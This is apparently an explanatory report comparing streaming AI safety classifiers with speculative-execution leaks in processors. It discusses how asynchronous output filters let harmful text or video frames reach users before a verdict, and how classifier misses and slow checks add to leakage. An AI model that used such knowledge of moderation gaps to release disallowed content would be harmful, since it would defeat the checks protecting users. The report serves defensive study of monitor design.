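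In the video test, the classifier was a video model that examined every chunk before viewers could see it. The number of harmful frames fell by 98%, but about one in ten unsafe clips still showed at least one, even though the check came first. Cao and colleagues also used this model as one of the detectors that decided which chunks were harmful, so it may have missed more than the result suggests. They compared it with having no defence, not with the same model giving its verdicts late, so the 98% includes the benefit of having a classifier as well as the benefit of waiting for it.

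### Does a slower check leak more?

Kavumba and colleagues' formula implies that the classifier's speed matters only when it can't keep up with the model. All seven versions of StreamGuard that they timed kept up with a model that took 9.8 milliseconds per token. The slowest, with a ρ of 0.97, still flagged some unsafe answers late and missed others. Its computing time can't explain those delays and misses.

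Cao and colleagues varied how often a moderator for still images looked at the video:

| Check | Harmful frames shown |
|---|---|
| image moderator, 1 frame per second | 14.20 |
| image moderator, 2 frames per second | 12.10 |
| image moderator, 16 frames per second | 9.36 |
| video model, every chunk | 0.91 |

In this test, what the checker could recognize mattered far more than how often it checked. Checking 16 times as often removed only a third of the harmful frames. Even that improvement may not come entirely from the shorter gaps between checks, because a moderator that sees more frames also has more chances to notice harm. The video model examined about as many frames of harmless clips as the image moderator that checked most often, but it left a tenth as many harmful frames. It judged each chunk as a moving sequence, and some harm is visible only in the order of events.

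The relationship also depends on the length of the answer. Once a check takes longer than writing the rest of the answer, further delay can't increase the leakage.

### Does the leak stay inside the window?

A processor can do only a limited amount of work on a wrong prediction. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which the processor saves its state, follows its prediction for at most *w* steps, and then checks the prediction. If it was correct, the processor commits the work. Otherwise, it returns to the saved state. The forbidden instructions can leave a trace only during those *w* steps. An attacker can repeat the process to steal more data, but each attempt is limited to *w* steps.

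In streaming, the delay of the safety check limits only the text that the service sends while waiting for a bad verdict. It doesn't limit disallowed text that earlier checks passed or that the checks never catch.

In Meltdown, the permission check catches every forbidden read, so the processor always discards the result and there is no equivalent of a classifier's miss. This is the largest gap in the comparison, because most of the text leaked by a service with a weak classifier may come from misses.

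### Speculation or premature commit?

Generating text before knowing whether it is allowed is speculation in the processor sense. This alone does not harm the user. NVIDIA's speculative generation feature, for example, always checks the output before returning it. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) suggests a similar order for models that repeat the same computation several times for each token. An early round would produce a draft, and the system would screen it for safety before showing the user any of it.

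Both designs speculate without releasing unchecked text. An asynchronous filter leaks because the service makes the text final, from the user's point of view, before it has the verdict. "Premature commit" describes this fault better than "speculation" does, because the commit is the step that has to wait for the verdict. The term also distinguishes streaming from Meltdown, in which the processor never commits the forbidden byte but leaks it through a side effect rather than through its official output, as the service does.

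The point of commitment depends on the recipient. Text becomes final for a reader when the application displays it, and for another program that acts on it when the application passes it on.

"Time of check to time of use" is an established name for a different ordering fault, in which a check is out of date by the time a system acts on it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) applies the term to agents that check something, such as the contents of a file, and then act on the result after the file has changed. A system with an asynchronous filter instead releases text before the check is finished. The term fits a blocking filter slightly better, since a sentence can pass its check and then take on a harmful meaning from what follows. However, the sentence itself doesn't change, and checking it again just before release wouldn't help, because the words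 that change its meaning don't exist yet.

"Premature commit" is also an incomplete description, because it covers only the leakage that a blocking check would prevent. It doesn't cover violations that the check misses, or passages that were acceptable when the service released them.

### Who has made the comparison

No published work appears to develop the comparison between streamed answers and speculative execution in processors. The closest is tianpan.co's *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (2026), a post for software developers that doesn't mention processors. It calls the release of a token an irreversible commitment and uses the name "speculative streaming with a visible retract" for showing text early and openly removing it if a check fails. *Streamed Tokens Are a Promise You Can't Take Back* (2026), also from tianpan.co, doesn't mention processors either. It applies the same idea to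 reliability, since a tool the model needs may return an error after the user has read the first half of the answer.

In a 2024 post, Schneier classed retracted chatbot answers as race conditions. A reader's comment on the post mentions Spectre and Meltdown in passing, while discussing faults inside processors, but doesn't match their steps to those of a chatbot. Frost instead presents withholding a piece of text as a case of runtime enforcement, the line of research that includes edit automata and Schneider's monitors.
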